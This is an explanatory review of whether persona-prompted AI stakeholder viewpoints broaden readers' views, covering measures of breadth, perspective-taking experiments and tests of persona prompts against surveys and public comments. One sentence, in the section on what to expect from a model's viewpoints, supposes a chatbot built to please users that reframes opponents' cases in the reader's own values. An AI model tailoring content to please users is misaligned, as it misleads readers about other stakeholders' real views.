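# Do AI-generated stakeholder perspectives broaden people's views?

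## What it means for a view to broaden, and how it is measured

A language model can describe a public issue from the position of a stakeholder, meaning a person or group that a decision affects or that has an interest in it. For a proposal to raise the minimum wage, a chatbot can write one paragraph as a dishwasher earning the current minimum, another as the owner of a small restaurant, and another as a regular customer. The dishwasher's paragraph will probably be about rent and hours, the owner's about payroll, and the customer's about the price of the meal. An instruction to answer as a particular kind of person or group is called a persona prompt, and some public tools now have such prompts built in. *AI-Voyager* (Gaikwad, Dixit and colleagues, 2026) describes a website for reading legislation on AI, where a reader can go through the same bill as a civilian, a policymaker, an AI developer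 or a philosopher might.

A person's view broadens when they can state and explain more considerations or positions than before, whether or not their own opinion changes. For example, a supporter of the wage rise who can now explain why a restaurant might cut shifts has a broader view, even if she supports the rise as firmly as before. Her view would not have broadened if she had drifted to neutrality because the owner's paragraph sounded reasonable, but could not say what was in it.

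### Taking a perspective, getting one, and reading a generated one

Psychologists distinguish perspective-taking, which is imagining how an issue looks to someone else, from perspective-getting, which is asking the person or hearing them out. In *Perspective Mistaking*, Eyal, Steffel and Epley (2018) base the distinction on where the information comes from. A perspective-taker infers from what she already knows, while a perspective-getter collects new information. In their experiments, only perspective-getting made people more accurate.

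A generated viewpoint fits neither description well, because the reader doesn't have to imagine anything and no dishwasher has spoken. It is probably closest to second-hand perspective-taking, in which a model infers the view from its training text about people like dishwashers. Gaikwad and colleagues present their viewpoints as analysis and don't claim to represent the communities concerned. Other tools require more of the user, who may debate the persona or write from its position. If the user rejects that position, writing from it means arguing against their own view, which psychologists call counter-attitudinal advocacy.

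The opposite worry is anchoring, or staying too close to a starting point. Users can anchor on their own opinion or on the model's text. People imagining what someone else thinks tend to start from their own view, and Eyal and colleagues cite earlier work in which people relied more on this egocentric default when they were short of time or attention. A user who reads the model's paragraph from the dishwasher's perspective before considering what dishwashers might think may never move far from it.

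In a single case, it can be hard to tell broadening from anchoring on the model's text. One participant in the *AI-Voyager* study followed a question the system had suggested about a 60-day data retention period in a bill on chatbots, and noticed that the bill did not require deletion afterwards. When later asked what the bill should clarify, the participant wanted to know what would happen to non-health information after the 60 days. This consideration was new and sensible, but the system had suggested the topic, and nobody knows what the participant would have noticed without that suggestion.

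### Five outcomes

If a study concludes that people who read the three paragraphs on the minimum wage "gained perspective", that could refer to any of five outcomes. A person can show a gain in one but not in another.

The most direct measure is the number of considerations a user can list. In *Argument Repertoire as a Reliable and Valid Measure of Opinion Quality*, Cappella, Price and Nir (2002) count the relevant reasons a person gives for her own opinion and those she thinks people of the opposite opinion might have. According to the Deliberative Democracy Institute Wiki's *Argument repertoire*, respondents said whether they were favorable to each US party, then wrote down why, and why other people might feel the opposite. They earned one point for each relevant reason, meaning one recognized as plausible in public debate. Knowing some nice Republicans, for example, would not count.

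The scorers did not judge whether reasons were true, because they thought that was too hard to establish from a survey answer. This is a gap when the viewpoints are AI-generated, since a user who repeats a false claim from the model's text scores the same as one who repeats a sound claim. The measure also covers only two sides of an issue, and the restaurant's customer may be on neither. A study of stakeholder viewpoints would also need to count the affected groups whose views a user can explain.

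A user may list five reasons an employer could have for opposing the wage rise and still be wrong about what employers think, so accuracy about another's view has to be measured separately. In the last experiment of Eyal and colleagues, one member of each of 104 couples predicted on a seven-point scale how far the partner would agree with 20 opinion statements, and the partner then gave the real answers. One of the scores was the average distance between the predictions and the answers. The same method works for a group, but it requires a survey of the group's members. If a user guesses that small employers would average 2.0 on the wage rise, and a survey of small employers gives 3.4, the error is 1.4 points.

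The choice of issues can bias this measure. Most people overestimate how much others agree with them. If researchers pick only issues on which two camps are known to disagree, anything that makes participants assume less agreement will make them more accurate, even if they have learned nothing about the other camp. A fair test also includes issues on which the camps agree.

Attitude shift is the change in a person's stated position from before the task to after it. It is the easiest of the five measures to collect because it only requires using one rating scale twice. Researchers can average the signed changes, so that moves up and down cancel out, or average the sizes of the changes. The two averages can differ widely, and neither is closely related to broadening as defined above.

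Another measure is how people feel toward their opponents. Political scientists usually measure this with a feeling thermometer, on which people rate a group from 0 (cold) to 100 (warm). Affective polarization is the gap between how warmly people feel toward their own political side and toward the other. Someone who gives her own party 80 and the other 30 has a gap of 50. The gap also shrinks if she cools toward her own party and feels no better about the other, so researchers need to report the two ratings separately. A related measure is how close people feel to a group. In *A Day in Their Shoes*, Yuan, Wang and colleagues (2025) had 100 people in China play through a working day as a janitor, firefighter, police officer or caregiver, in a text game that GPT-4o wrote as they played. Afterwards, the players rated how close they felt to such workers on the Inclusion of the Other in the Self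 scale, by choosing from several pairs of circles that overlap to different degrees.

All four of these describe one person at a time. Variety across users is a property of the group, and a fall in it is called homogenization. Researchers can measure the variety of ratings with the standard deviation. For arguments, they can count how many different ones the whole group produced or compute how similar the texts are. *Human Creativity in the Age of LLMs* (2024) measured the two levels separately, with one diversity score for each participant's ideas and another for ideas sampled across participants in the same condition. *More Is Not More* (2026), which studies opinions simulated by models, also distinguishes how spread out opinions are within one condition from how much the range of opinions differs between two conditions. For example, two chatbots might each make their own users' views more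 alike while the views of the two groups remain far apart.

### What self-reports leave out

Asking people whether they saw new perspectives is easier than any of this, but their answers are weak evidence. In an experiment from before the chatbot era, *Helping users discover perspectives* (Draws, Liu and Tintarev, 2020) gave 158 people groups of keywords from an online abortion debate and asked them to match each group to one of 16 written viewpoints. For 28 participants, the best of several topic models (statistical methods that group words by how they occur together) had sorted the keywords. Another 26 saw important words from the debate in random groups. Participants with the sorted keywords found an average of 4.39 of the six correct viewpoints, compared with 3.50 for those with the random groups. But when both rated, on a five-point scale, whether they were now better aware of the possible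 viewpoints, their averages were close, at 3.50 and 3.38 respectively. Draws and colleagues suspect that seeing the list of 16 viewpoints, as every participant did, may have been enough to make people feel more aware.

*Human Thinking under Plural LLM Assistance* (Kumar, Vincentius and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar result from a mathematics experiment with 315 usable participants in four conditions. About 70% of those who worked through problems alongside two AI "peers" that made typical student mistakes said they had learned something, against 43% of those who worked without AI. On a later test without help, the AI group got about 48% of answers right and the other group about 42%, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The sample was about half the size the researchers had calculated they needed, so the experiment could have missed a small real gain. Confidence is no more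 reliable a measure than self-reported learning. Predictors in the couples experiment thought they had got 13.7 of the 20 answers exactly right but had got only 6.2, and the more confident ones were not noticeably more accurate.

The best-known questionnaire in this area has a related weakness, which is that it relies on people's descriptions of themselves. Davis (1980), in *A Multidimensional Approach to Individual Differences in Empathy*, developed what became the Interpersonal Reactivity Index, a set of four seven-item scales. He started with more than 50 statements, gave successive versions to several hundred people, and kept the items that clustered together. On the perspective-taking scale (IRI-PT), respondents rate statements such as one about trying to "look at everybody's side of a disagreement" from 0 (does not describe me well) to 4 (describes me very well). Eckerd College's *Interpersonal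 Reactivity Index* page describes the score as a measure of people's reported tendency to adopt others' points of view in everyday life.

People's self-reported tendency to take others' perspectives is a poor measure of their ability to do so, though *How Well Can We Assess Our Ability to Understand Others' Feelings?* notes that many studies use self-reports as a stand-in for ability. *Are self-report cognitive empathy ratings valid proxies for cognitive empathy ability?* (2019) pooled 85 studies with 14,327 participants and found that such self-ratings explain about 1% of the variance in performance on tasks that test whether people can read others' thoughts and feelings (a correlation of roughly 0.1). IRI-PT scores are also unlikely to change after ten minutes with a chatbot, because they reflect everyday habits, which need longer to change. The scale is more useful before the task, for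 checking that the groups in an experiment started out alike, which is how Yuan and colleagues used the full index.

Users' reports that a tool gave them new perspectives are evidence that they liked it and felt informed. These reports don't establish whether the perspectives were new to them, whether they were accurate, or whether the next user got the same ones.

### A group can narrow while every member broadens

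An invented example shows how much results for individuals can differ from results for the group. Five users rate the minimum wage rise from 1 (strongly oppose) to 7 (strongly support) and list the considerations they can think of. They then all read the same generated viewpoints, put them away, and repeat both tasks.

| User | Rating before | Considerations before | Rating after | Considerations after |
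|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | job losses, higher prices | 3 | job losses, higher prices, household bills, staff turnover |
| B | 2 | job losses, small firms closing | 3 | the same four as A |
| C | 4 | higher prices, regional living costs | 4 | the same four as A |
| D | 6 | household bills, staff turnover | 5 | the same four as A |
| E | 7 | child poverty, bargaining power | 5 | the same four as A |

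The mean rating is 4 both before and after, so comparing only the averages would show no effect. The signed changes (+2, +1, 0, −1, −2) add up to zero, but the average size of a change is 1.2 points. The standard deviation, taking the five users as the whole group, falls from 2.28 (√(26/5)) to 0.89 (√(4/5)).

Whether the users' considerations broadened depends on whether we count them per user or across the group. Each user goes from listing two to listing four, which is broadening on any reasonable scoring. But the number of distinct considerations across the group falls from eight to four, all of which someone had listed at the start. Nobody now lists small firms closing, regional living costs, child poverty or bargaining power. User E lists twice as many considerations as before, but neither of the two she started with. She may not have forgotten them, but if the five users discussed the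 policy now, none would have child poverty on their list.

This outcome is not necessarily bad. People who learn the same relevant fact should move closer together, so some convergence would be an improvement if A and E had both been wrong about how many jobs were at stake. The loss of considerations is harder to defend this way, because nothing refuted the four that disappeared.

Experiments have found similar patterns. *Human diversity fuels collective creativity that large language models cannot simulate* (2026) reports a preregistered study of metaphor writing in which AI-generated ideas generally raised the ratings of individual writers' work but made the whole pool less diverse. The pool stayed diverse when the AI only refined the writers' own ideas. *How Did Writing Change At CHI?* (2026) cites work by Padmakumar and He that is closer to opinions, in which co-writing with a model made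 argumentative essays more alike across authors. *GenAI as an 'Invisible Hand' in Opinion Dynamics* (2026) provides a parallel for the ratings column with a simulation in which a model instructed to be neutral pulled a group's more extreme opinions toward the middle.

### What to compare the viewpoints with

The table above has no comparison group, a flaw shared by many real studies. Ratings at the ends of a scale can only move inward, and part of any extreme answer is noise that will not repeat, so Users A and E might have moved toward the middle even if they had spent the ten minutes on something unrelated. The lists might also have grown just because people think of more the second time.

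A control condition deals with this, but different controls answer different questions.

| What the comparison group does | What the comparison can establish |
|---|---|
| Answers twice, with no task in between | Whether answers would have changed anyway |
| Thinks about the stakeholders alone, for the same time | Whether the model adds anything to the user's own effort |
| Reads one neutral AI answer of similar length | Whether separate viewpoints add anything to plain information |
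| Reads viewpoints that people wrote | Whether it matters that a model wrote them |

Yuan and colleagues had none of these. All 100 participants played the game, and they were randomly assigned only to different occupations. Their answers about the occupations changed significantly on most topics between the questionnaires before and after the game, which is somewhat informative. But they rated their closeness to the workers only after playing, so we can't tell whether it rose.

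A badly chosen control can also make an intervention seem more beneficial than it is. In many empathy experiments, one group is told to imagine a suffering person's feelings and the other is told to remain objective. *Is Empathy the Default Response to Suffering?* (McAuliffe et al., 2020) pooled 177 effects from 85 papers, including experiments with a third group that received neither instruction. Compared with that third group, people told to remain objective felt less concern, while those told to imagine the person's feelings did not feel significantly more. A study of AI-generated perspectives would make the same mistake if it compared rich stakeholder viewpoints with a deliberately dry or one-sided answer and credited the viewpoints with the whole difference.

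The neutral AI answer is the most relevant control for persona prompts, and Gaikwad and colleagues used a version of it. Their 24 participants, all aged 18 to 24, each explored one bill with only a general analysis and another with five viewpoints available as well. Both conditions used the same model, documents and citations, and allowed nine minutes of exploration. Participants then answered questions aloud with the AI hidden, which is the better design because otherwise they could repeat what was on the screen. The outcome measure is weaker. The findings on breadth are themes that two researchers drew from transcripts, so they are better evidence of what participants valued about the viewpoints than of how much the viewpoints added.

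*EJAI* (2026) studied 15 residents preparing for a simulated town hall on data centers. Each worked without AI, with a single chatbot, and with a system that included stakeholder personas. That system also flagged missing data and laid out the arguments in a matrix, so any of the three features could explain any improvement in reasoning. The paper therefore makes claims only about each condition as a whole.

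Samples of 15 or 24 people are another problem, because studies that small can miss real differences between conditions. Researchers often express a difference between two conditions as an effect size, d, which is the difference divided by the standard deviation. By convention, 0.2 is small and 0.8 is large. If readers of stakeholder viewpoints list 4.0 considerations, readers of a neutral answer list 3.5, and the standard deviation is 1.0, then d is 0.5. A study comparing two separate groups needs about 64 people in each to have an 80% chance of detecting an effect of that size. A study needs fewer people if every participant goes through all conditions, but participants then carry what they learned in one condition into the next.

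The most demanding comparison is with human-written viewpoints, but what it tests depends on who writes them. A study in which a journalist imagines the dishwasher's view compares two kinds of perspective-taking, while one in which dishwashers write for themselves compares a model's guess with perspective-getting. Both texts should also carry the same label, or none, because readers might otherwise respond differently to a text just because they know a real person wrote it.

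## What taking another's perspective does without AI

People can think about a minimum wage rise from a restaurant owner's side without a chatbot's help. Psychologists have run experiments on this for decades, and AI-generated perspectives are useful only if they do better than unaided imagining. Imagining another person's view could make someone understand it more accurately, become more open to it, or act differently, but the experiments suggest that one of these effects often occurs without the others.

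### People start from their own view

*Perspective Taking as Egocentric Anchoring and Adjustment* (Epley, Keysar and colleagues, 2004) explains how people anchor on their own view when they imagine someone else's. They start from their own view and adjust it in steps until the result seems plausible for the other person. Because they stop at the first plausible answer, they usually adjust too little. Suppose a supporter rates the wage rise 7 out of 7 and would find any rating from 2 to 5 plausible for a restaurant owner. Adjusting down from 7, she will guess about 5.

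One of their experiments tested this with answering machine messages. In one of 12 scenarios, Tom sees a comedian and either loves or hates the show, depending on the version. Either way, he leaves a friend the same message about "how hilarious he really is". The 96 students predicted whether the friend, who doesn't know how Tom's evening went, would hear sarcasm.

The friend hears the same words in both versions, so a student's prediction shouldn't depend on which version the student read. But students who had three seconds to answer expected the friend to hear sarcasm in 66% of messages after a bad event and only 28% after a good one. Students told to take their time gave 50% and 45%, a gap that could easily be due to chance. The test statistics imply that hurrying had an effect of d ≈ 0.6 after bad events and 0.8 after good ones. Hurried students also took longer to give answers that went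 against their own reading (about 1.0 seconds) than answers that matched it (0.8), which fits the idea that moving away from one's own view takes effort.

An incentive to be accurate also helps. In another of the experiments, 61 students tasted Coke and Pepsi, knowing which was which, and estimated what percentage of people could tell them apart without being told. In an earlier test, 50% could. Students guessed 64.8% on average, but those who could win a $50 gift certificate for the best estimate guessed 54.4% (d ≈ 0.7).

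This remedy may not work when someone else supplies the starting point. Epley and colleagues note that rewards for accuracy often fail to reduce anchoring when the experimenter provides the number. People then mostly look for reasons the number might be right, and trying harder can just produce more of these reasons. A chatbot's paragraph is also a starting point from outside, so asking users to think carefully about it might help less than asking them to think carefully about their own guess.

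The theory probably applies less to close friends, whose views people already know, and to groups that seem very different, for which people may rely on a stereotype instead. For example, a wage supporter who thinks of employers as greedy may not start from her own view. The voicemail experiment measured only how much students relied on what they themselves knew. It didn't compare their predictions with real listeners' reactions, so it doesn't show whether the unhurried students understood the friend better.

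### Imagining a mind and asking about it

Most people expect perspective-taking to make them more accurate. Eyal and colleagues described several of their tests to 336 people online, and about 68% predicted that participants told to put themselves in the other person's shoes would do better than those who weren't. Only 16% predicted the reverse.

The 25 experiments that followed did not support the majority's view. In the first 15, participants tried to read emotions from faces or postures, tell real smiles from fake ones, or spot lies. In the next nine, they mostly predicted the tastes and opinions of romantic partners or of strangers they had just met. Across all 25, people told to take the other person's perspective were slightly less accurate than people given no such instruction (d = −0.23, 95% confidence interval −0.32 to −0.13). Results varied between experiments, and perspective-takers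 did better in one test with fake smiles. The results suggest that the instruction doesn't help, but it isn't clear that it does much harm.

In the first 15 experiments, perspective-takers took longer to answer and reported more effort, so lack of trying doesn't explain their failure. In four of these experiments, a separate task measured how much people relied on knowledge that the other person lacked, and perspective-takers relied on it less (d = −0.28). They moved away from their own view without getting closer to the right one. For example, if someone lowers her guess for restaurant owners from 5 to 2 and owners actually average 4, she has become less egocentric but her error has doubled.

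The experiment with 104 couples compared this kind of imagining with asking the partner directly. Some predictors spent five minutes writing about a day in their partner's life, as if they were the partner. Others spent five minutes asking their partner about either all or half of the 20 opinion statements, without using the rating scale. A control group used whatever strategy they liked.

| What the predictor did | Average error on the seven-point scale | Exactly right, out of 20 | Believed exactly right, out of 20 |
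|---|---|---|---|
| Used any strategy | 1.46 | 4.9 | 12.6 |
| Imagined the partner's day | 1.71 | 4.0 | 13.5 |
| Asked about the even-numbered statements | 1.15 | 7.4 | 14.5 |
| Asked about the odd-numbered statements | 1.21 | 6.4 | 13.5 |
| Asked about all statements | 0.88 | 8.6 | 14.8 |

Asking about everything reduced the average error by 40% compared with the control group (d = 1.85). Imagining increased it (d = 0.68), although the increase was significant on only one of three measures of accuracy. The exact effect sizes are uncertain because each group had only about 21 couples, but asking clearly worked better than imagining.

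Couples who discussed only half of the statements became more accurate on those statements but did no better than the control group on the rest. They learned what they had asked about and didn't become better at reading their partners in general. However, the researchers had chosen largely unrelated statements, and learning is more likely to carry over somewhat when opinions are related.

Asking may also have changed the predictors' own opinions. Predictors rated their opinions after the conversation, and those who had asked about all the statements agreed with their partners more than the control group did (a correlation of 0.44 compared with 0.31). Eyal and colleagues suspect social influence. If they are right, even the best way of learning someone's view can move people toward it, so a similar shift after reading a chatbot's text wouldn't by itself mean that something had gone wrong.

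Everyone in these experiments, including the control groups, had to predict what another person thought or felt, which limits what the results show about broadening. In ordinary life, a voter may never wonder what a wage rise would mean for a restaurant owner, and asking her to imagine it could bring to mind things she already knows. Eyal and colleagues make this point about politicians, saying that taking citizens' perspective might remind them to use what they know about citizens without making that knowledge more accurate. The voter could therefore list more considerations after imagining the owner's perspective and still be just as wrong about how owners see them.

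### Arguing the other side's case

People can understand a view without being open to it. Psychologists have long known that people who come up with arguments against their own position often persuade themselves a little. In an example from the Stanford Graduate School of Business, an opponent of stricter gun laws might soften after listing reasons why such laws could be reasonable. This would seem to work even better if the opponent imagined being someone who supports the laws.

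*Perspective Taking and Self-Persuasion* (Catapano, Tormala and Rucker, 2019) reports three preregistered experiments, with 2,734 participants in total, in which people generated arguments for the side they opposed. Those who did this while taking the perspective of someone on that side became less receptive to it, and changed their attitudes less, than those who only generated arguments. The experiments averaged about 900 participants. With that many people split into two equal groups, an experiment has an 80% chance of detecting an effect of about d = 0.2, so the effects could be reliable but small.

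The proposed explanation is that the result depends on whose values the arguments fit. According to the summary by the Institute for Public Relations, people who argue from the perspective of someone with different values think of reasons that appeal to that person's values rather than their own. If the imagined person disagrees with them about the issue but shares their values, they still find the reasons acceptable.

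In the minimum wage case, a supporter who looks for objections on her own might think of dishwashers losing shifts, which would trouble her because she cares about dishwashers. If she imagines a restaurant owner who dislikes regulation, she might write that the government has no business setting pay. That objection may be closer to what the owner thinks, but it gives her no reason to change her mind. She could understand more of the other side and still become more convinced of her own opinion. The experiments measured receptiveness and attitudes, so they don't show that taking an opponent's perspective narrows what people can explain.

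Evidence from arguments that other people wrote supports this account. In an experiment in *Social values as arguments*, 60 participants rated arguments that connected values with similar, unrelated or opposing motives. Arguments with similar values averaged 6.48 for persuasiveness, compared with 6.02 for unrelated values (d = 0.52) and 5.75 for opposing ones (d = 0.75). These d values match a formula for separate groups, although the same people rated all the arguments. Using the standard deviation of the differences between each person's ratings would make the d values about half as large.

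### Moral arguments and climate policy

Newer experiments seem to point the other way. *Moral perspective-taking can reduce polarization around climate policy in the United States* (Hurst and Hurst, 2026) reports four online studies on the transition from fossil fuels and on bans on fracking. The exercise combined arguing against one's own view with moral framing, which means basing a message on moral values. It had a significant effect on policy support in all four studies, and the researchers conclude that it helps to moderate views. In the first two, it increased cognitive empathy (understanding how others think and feel) for people with opposing views. In the last two, it reduced resistance to changing one's opinion and affected people's willingness to act on the issue. Four positive results on the same outcome make a fluke unlikely, but they don't mean the effect is large.

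Hurst and Hurst tested "moral perspective-taking", a package that includes arguing against one's own view. Catapano and colleagues also consider such arguing effective, so the two studies conflict less than the name suggests. But Catapano and colleagues found that adding an opponent's perspective to the task weakens its effect. Both teams could be right if writing the arguments produces most of the benefit and imagining the opponent reduces it somewhat.

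Both teams measured attitudes, so differences in outcome measures can't explain the conflict, but values might. If so, the exercise on climate policy should work well when participants find moral reasons they can accept themselves, as when a fracking opponent thinks about families who depend on the jobs. It should work less well when they write only what they suppose an opponent finds moral. This explanation is still a guess. To test it, researchers would have to give everyone the same issue and separately vary whose values the arguments appeal to and whether participants imagine an opponent. They would also need a group that writes nothing about the issue.

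Moral framing has a mixed record on climate. Voit, Twardawski and Fischer (2026), in *Es braucht mehr als die richtigen Worte*, describe their new test of messages tailored to the audience's moral values as sobering. Reinero, Sinclair and colleagues (2026), in *Red, blue, and morally alike*, are more positive, but their subtitle adds the condition that "we don't make incorrect assumptions". Both papers concern messages that someone else has written, so neither contradicts Hurst and Hurst, whose participants produced their own arguments. They do suggest that writers need to know another group's values well to appeal to them effectively.

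Even an exercise that changes people's opinions may not change what they do. In *Perspective-taking with affected others to promote climate change mitigation* (2023), participants either took the perspective of a person affected by climate change or tried to stay objective about him. The two groups didn't differ significantly in donations, in signing a petition or in approval of climate policy. McAuliffe and colleagues found that instructions to stay objective can reduce concern, so this comparison should have made perspective-taking look more effective than it is.

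### Showing people how a policy affects others

In all the experiments on arguing, participants had to produce the reasons themselves. A system can also supply those reasons, which is closer to what a chatbot does with a persona prompt. In *Policy Sandboxing*, Mauri, Hsu and colleagues (2024) designed a website for trying out policies before governments introduce them. Policymakers post a proposal and citizens give their first reactions. The site then shows the citizens how the proposal affects other people, often in ways that conflict with the citizens' own interests, and asks them to reconsider.

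In one study, 420 online participants saw other people's positions as text, images or both. Both formats influenced whether participants changed their opinions, and text had the stronger effect. This is mildly encouraging for chatbots, which mostly produce text, though a changed opinion isn't necessarily a broader view.

Who or what produces the material also matters. The site is meant to expose citizens to the experiences and concerns of others in their community, which would make it a secondhand form of perspective-getting. But the experiment varied the format and not the source, so it doesn't show whether a tenant's own account would have worked better than one that a researcher or a language model wrote on the tenant's behalf. It therefore doesn't establish that AI-generated viewpoints can replace real ones.

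Mauri and colleagues also cite a finding by Kwak and colleagues that fits the value account. Persuasion hindered deliberation when it exposed people to information too far from their own views, but could help when the distance was modest. People may often be least ready to accept the reasons of stakeholders whose views they know least about.

### What to expect from a model's viewpoints

Imagining another person's view fails mainly because people lack information about that person, and trying harder or meaning well can't supply it. A paragraph written by a model could, so it should help most when the reader knows little about the stakeholder and the paragraph is accurate. If the model is wrong about restaurant owners, the reader replaces her own bad guess with the model's. She is unlikely to notice, since the couples in the experiment were about equally confident whether they had imagined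 their partner's views or asked about them.

Any gain in accuracy should also be narrow. A paragraph about an owner's payroll should improve readers' predictions about payroll, but have little effect on their predictions of owners' views on unions or immigration, unless those opinions are closely related. Researchers should therefore test readers on topics the text covered and topics it left out. If readers improve equally on both, the improvement probably comes from something other than the information in the text.

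The choice of control group could decide the result. A useless chatbot might look good compared with people asked to imagine the stakeholders' views unaided, because the couples who imagined their partner's views this way were, if anything, less accurate than those free to use any strategy. A study of accuracy therefore needs a third group that makes the same predictions without instructions or AI.

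The number of considerations a reader can list and her openness to the stakeholder's position may well move in opposite directions. Paragraphs that faithfully present an owner's values should add considerations she wouldn't have thought of, but may not persuade her. Translating the owner's case into the reader's own values should persuade her more but teach her less about owners. A chatbot designed to please its users might tend to write the translated version, which would look like a success in a study that measured only attitude change.

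## What a persona prompt changes in the viewpoints a model writes

Generated viewpoints can correct a reader's guesses about restaurant owners only if they contain things that owners would actually say. What a model writes depends partly on the prompt. A user can ask for opinions in general, name a stakeholder, describe the stakeholder in detail, or take the description from a real person's survey record. For the minimum wage, the four prompts might look like this:

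| Kind of prompt | Example |
|---|---|
| Plain request | What do people think about raising the minimum wage? |
| Named stakeholder | You own a small restaurant. What do you think about raising the minimum wage? |
| Detailed profile | You are Tom Reed, 52, a married Methodist and moderate Republican who owns a small restaurant in Ohio. What do you think about raising the minimum wage? |
| Profile from survey data | The same, but with the age, sex, region, job and party of someone who answered a survey |

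The extra information could make the viewpoints more varied or more faithful to real stakeholders. Varied viewpoints aren't necessarily faithful, since a model could write five very different objections to the wage rise that no owner holds.

### Asking for opinions in general

*How Far Can We Extract Diverse Perspectives from Large Language Models?* (Hayati, Lee and colleagues, 2023) reports an early test of plain requests. The researchers gave GPT-4 statements such as the social norm "It's good to be a hard worker" and asked for opinions from different people, each with a stance, a reason and the criteria behind it, such as productivity or health. They kept asking until GPT-4 had written up to 20 opinions on a statement, then counted the different criteria, treating those with similar meanings as one. For comparison, crowd-workers wrote as many opinions as they could on 100 of the social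 norms and 67 claims from an online debate forum.

The workers' opinions covered slightly more criteria than GPT-4's. Opinions agreeing with the statement averaged 9.2 criteria per social norm against GPT-4's 8.1, and 10.6 per forum claim against 7.9. A single worker usually covered fewer criteria than GPT-4, but two workers together tended to cover at least as many. So even a 2023 model could probably have added criteria to one person's list, as could a second person. GPT-4 also extracted and grouped the criteria in the workers' writing, so the comparison isn't fully independent of the model. The workers were disproportionately white people with bachelor's degrees, and a more mixed pair might have covered more.

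Counting criteria can make a list look more varied than it is. GPT-4's three sample objections to hard work came with nine criteria, including burnout, family and peace of mind, but all three were about how hard work harms the worker. One person's three objections also began with burnout, but the other two were that working smart can be more effective and that the value of hard work depends on the context.

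### Naming a stakeholder and adding detail

*More Is Not More* tested newer models and separately tested several choices that tool designers often make together. Seven models, including GPT-5.4-mini, Gemini 3 Flash and Llama 4 Maverick, answered 100 open-ended questions that real chatbot users had asked, such as why some men are uncomfortable with assertive women. Another model then extracted the individual opinions from the answers, and software measured the average difference in meaning between them.

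Adding a request to "consider diverse perspectives" had almost no effect on variety. Raising the temperature, a setting that makes a model's word choice more random, had almost no effect either. Giving the model a personality, such as skeptical or warm, helped somewhat, but only about 37% as much as giving it an occupation, as in "You are an elementary school teacher."

Giving a model a different occupation for each of 20 answers made its opinions more varied in all seven models. Even in the model with the weakest effect, opinions became more varied on roughly 81 of the 100 questions. The models gave fewer opinions in total when they had personas, but these fell into more categories. On the minimum wage, for example, 20 answers written without personas might all weigh higher pay against lost jobs, while an answer written as a teacher might bring up pupils whose parents work two shifts.

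Further detail about the teacher added little variety. Adding a name and demographics (Sarah Johnson, a 34-year-old Black woman in Atlanta) reduced variety in three models and didn't consistently help the others. Adding her income, religion and political leaning changed almost nothing, though a 150-word life story then brought a small gain. In a blinded comparison of 42 pairs of answers, human judges called the occupation-only answer broader 38% of the time and the one with demographics broader 29% of the time, a difference that could be due to chance. Demographic details may have reduced variety by pushing models toward a stereotype, but the experiment didn't test this.

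A designer who wants variety should therefore add more stakeholders before adding detail about each one. With the 20 personas split into four groups of five, 59% to 82% of the opinion categories in one group had no close match in another. Some of this is noise, since about 30% of categories had no close match even between two random halves of the plain answers, but the remaining difference is large.

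Following up twice with "What else do you think about this topic?" also increased variety in every model. Letting five personas read and respond to one another increased the spread of opinions too, but in these group discussions detailed personas raised the number of opinion categories by only 15%, compared with 46% when they answered separately and 82% when they got follow-up questions. A tool that shows each persona what the others have written may therefore lose some of the variety that detailed personas add.

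These results don't show that real teachers would recognize the opinions the model wrote as a teacher. The measure gives higher scores to opinions that differ more from each other, so it could in principle give high scores to implausible ones.

### Using a real person's details

The fourth kind of prompt could produce more faithful viewpoints because its details describe a real person. Some tools, such as Agora, draw on interviews, which can record a person's reasons as well as their circumstances. Survey records are easier to get but usually less detailed.

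Jang, Min and colleagues (2026), in *From Simulated Citizens to Simulated Deliberation*, tested invented profiles and real records in South Korea. They began with 640 invented citizens whose profiles drew on census data. Each citizen chose between two positions on each of eight policy questions from national surveys, and the researchers repeated the test with less and less information in the prompt. The table shows the percentage who chose the first position on four of the questions when the model was GPT-6-sol.

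| Question | No persona | "Korean citizen" | Four demographic facts | Full life story | Real survey |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Climate adaptation over energy transition | 1 | 19 | 89 | 97 | 70 |
| Renewable energy over recycling technology | 100 | 100 | 76 | 12 | 51 |
| Penalties over voluntary environmental efforts | 18 | 16 | 38 | 43 | 54 |
| Flexible work over higher parental-leave benefits | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 61 |
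| Average error on all eight questions, in points | 41 | 39 | 30 | 31 | – |

The demographic facts (sex, age, education and region) reduced the average error by about a quarter. Adding the life story didn't reduce it further, but it did change the answers a great deal. On climate technology, it took support for renewables from 76% to 12%, when the real figure was 51%. A designer might mistake this change for greater realism, although the estimate had gone from too high to too low.

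The personas also understated differences between individuals. On the original questionnaire, two real people of the same sex, age group, education and region picked the same first and second choices 4–8% of the time, while two such personas did so 46–47% of the time. When a survey found that one group favored a position more than another, the personas got the direction right in 49 of 110 comparisons and wrong in 51, with 10 ties. All six models in the study, including two GPT-6 models and Claude Haiku 5.5, were off by 23 to 31 points on average, so the problem isn't confined to old models.

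Jang and colleagues then used real records from a 2017 public deliberation on whether to resume building two nuclear reactors. They gave each of 498 personas a participant's age, sex, province, occupation and party. Before any discussion, 57% of the real participants who took a side wanted construction to resume. Among the personas, the figure ranged from 29% to 89% depending on the model, and five of the six models differed significantly from the real panel. The personas were better this time at reproducing which of two groups was more supportive, and they usually got this right when the real groups clearly differed.

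A person's party and province leave out most of what shapes their opinion on a reactor, so this was a weak test of what detailed personal data could do. When the researchers told each persona how its real counterpart had first answered, the final results came closer to the panel's, but mostly because the personas took the side they were told to take. The model adds less to the survey when more of a persona's accuracy comes from opinions in its prompt.

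### Checking generated claims against real ones

A survey can show whether a persona picks the right side, but people reading stakeholder viewpoints mostly see reasons. US federal agencies have a large collection of such reasons because they usually invite comments on a proposed rule before making it final. For *DOCKET*, Spangher, Peale and colleagues (2026) collected 42.3 million comments and used 558 rulemakings to test how closely models could reproduce what commenters had written.

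Stakeholders did argue differently in the real comments. The main concern was economic in 63% of industry comments and legal in 67% of those from law firms, while labor unions wrote most often about safety. A faithful persona prompt should reproduce some of these differences.

Each model read the individual requirements in a proposed rule and listed the claims that commenters were likely to make. Spangher and colleagues scored the lists with two measures:

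- Claim precision is the share of the model's claims that a real commenter also made.
- Claim recall is the share of the real commenters' claims that the model also made.

If a model writes 50 claims about a rule and 10 of them make the same point as some human claim, its precision is 10/50, or 20%. Those 10 can match more than 10 human claims, because several people may make the same point. If they match 16 of 40 human claims, the model's recall is 16/40, or 40%. GPT-5-mini's real scores without personas are close to these.

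GPT-4o-mini judged whether two claims made the same point; being on the same topic wasn't enough. A person who judged 52 of the same pairs without seeing the model's answers agreed with it on 87% of them.

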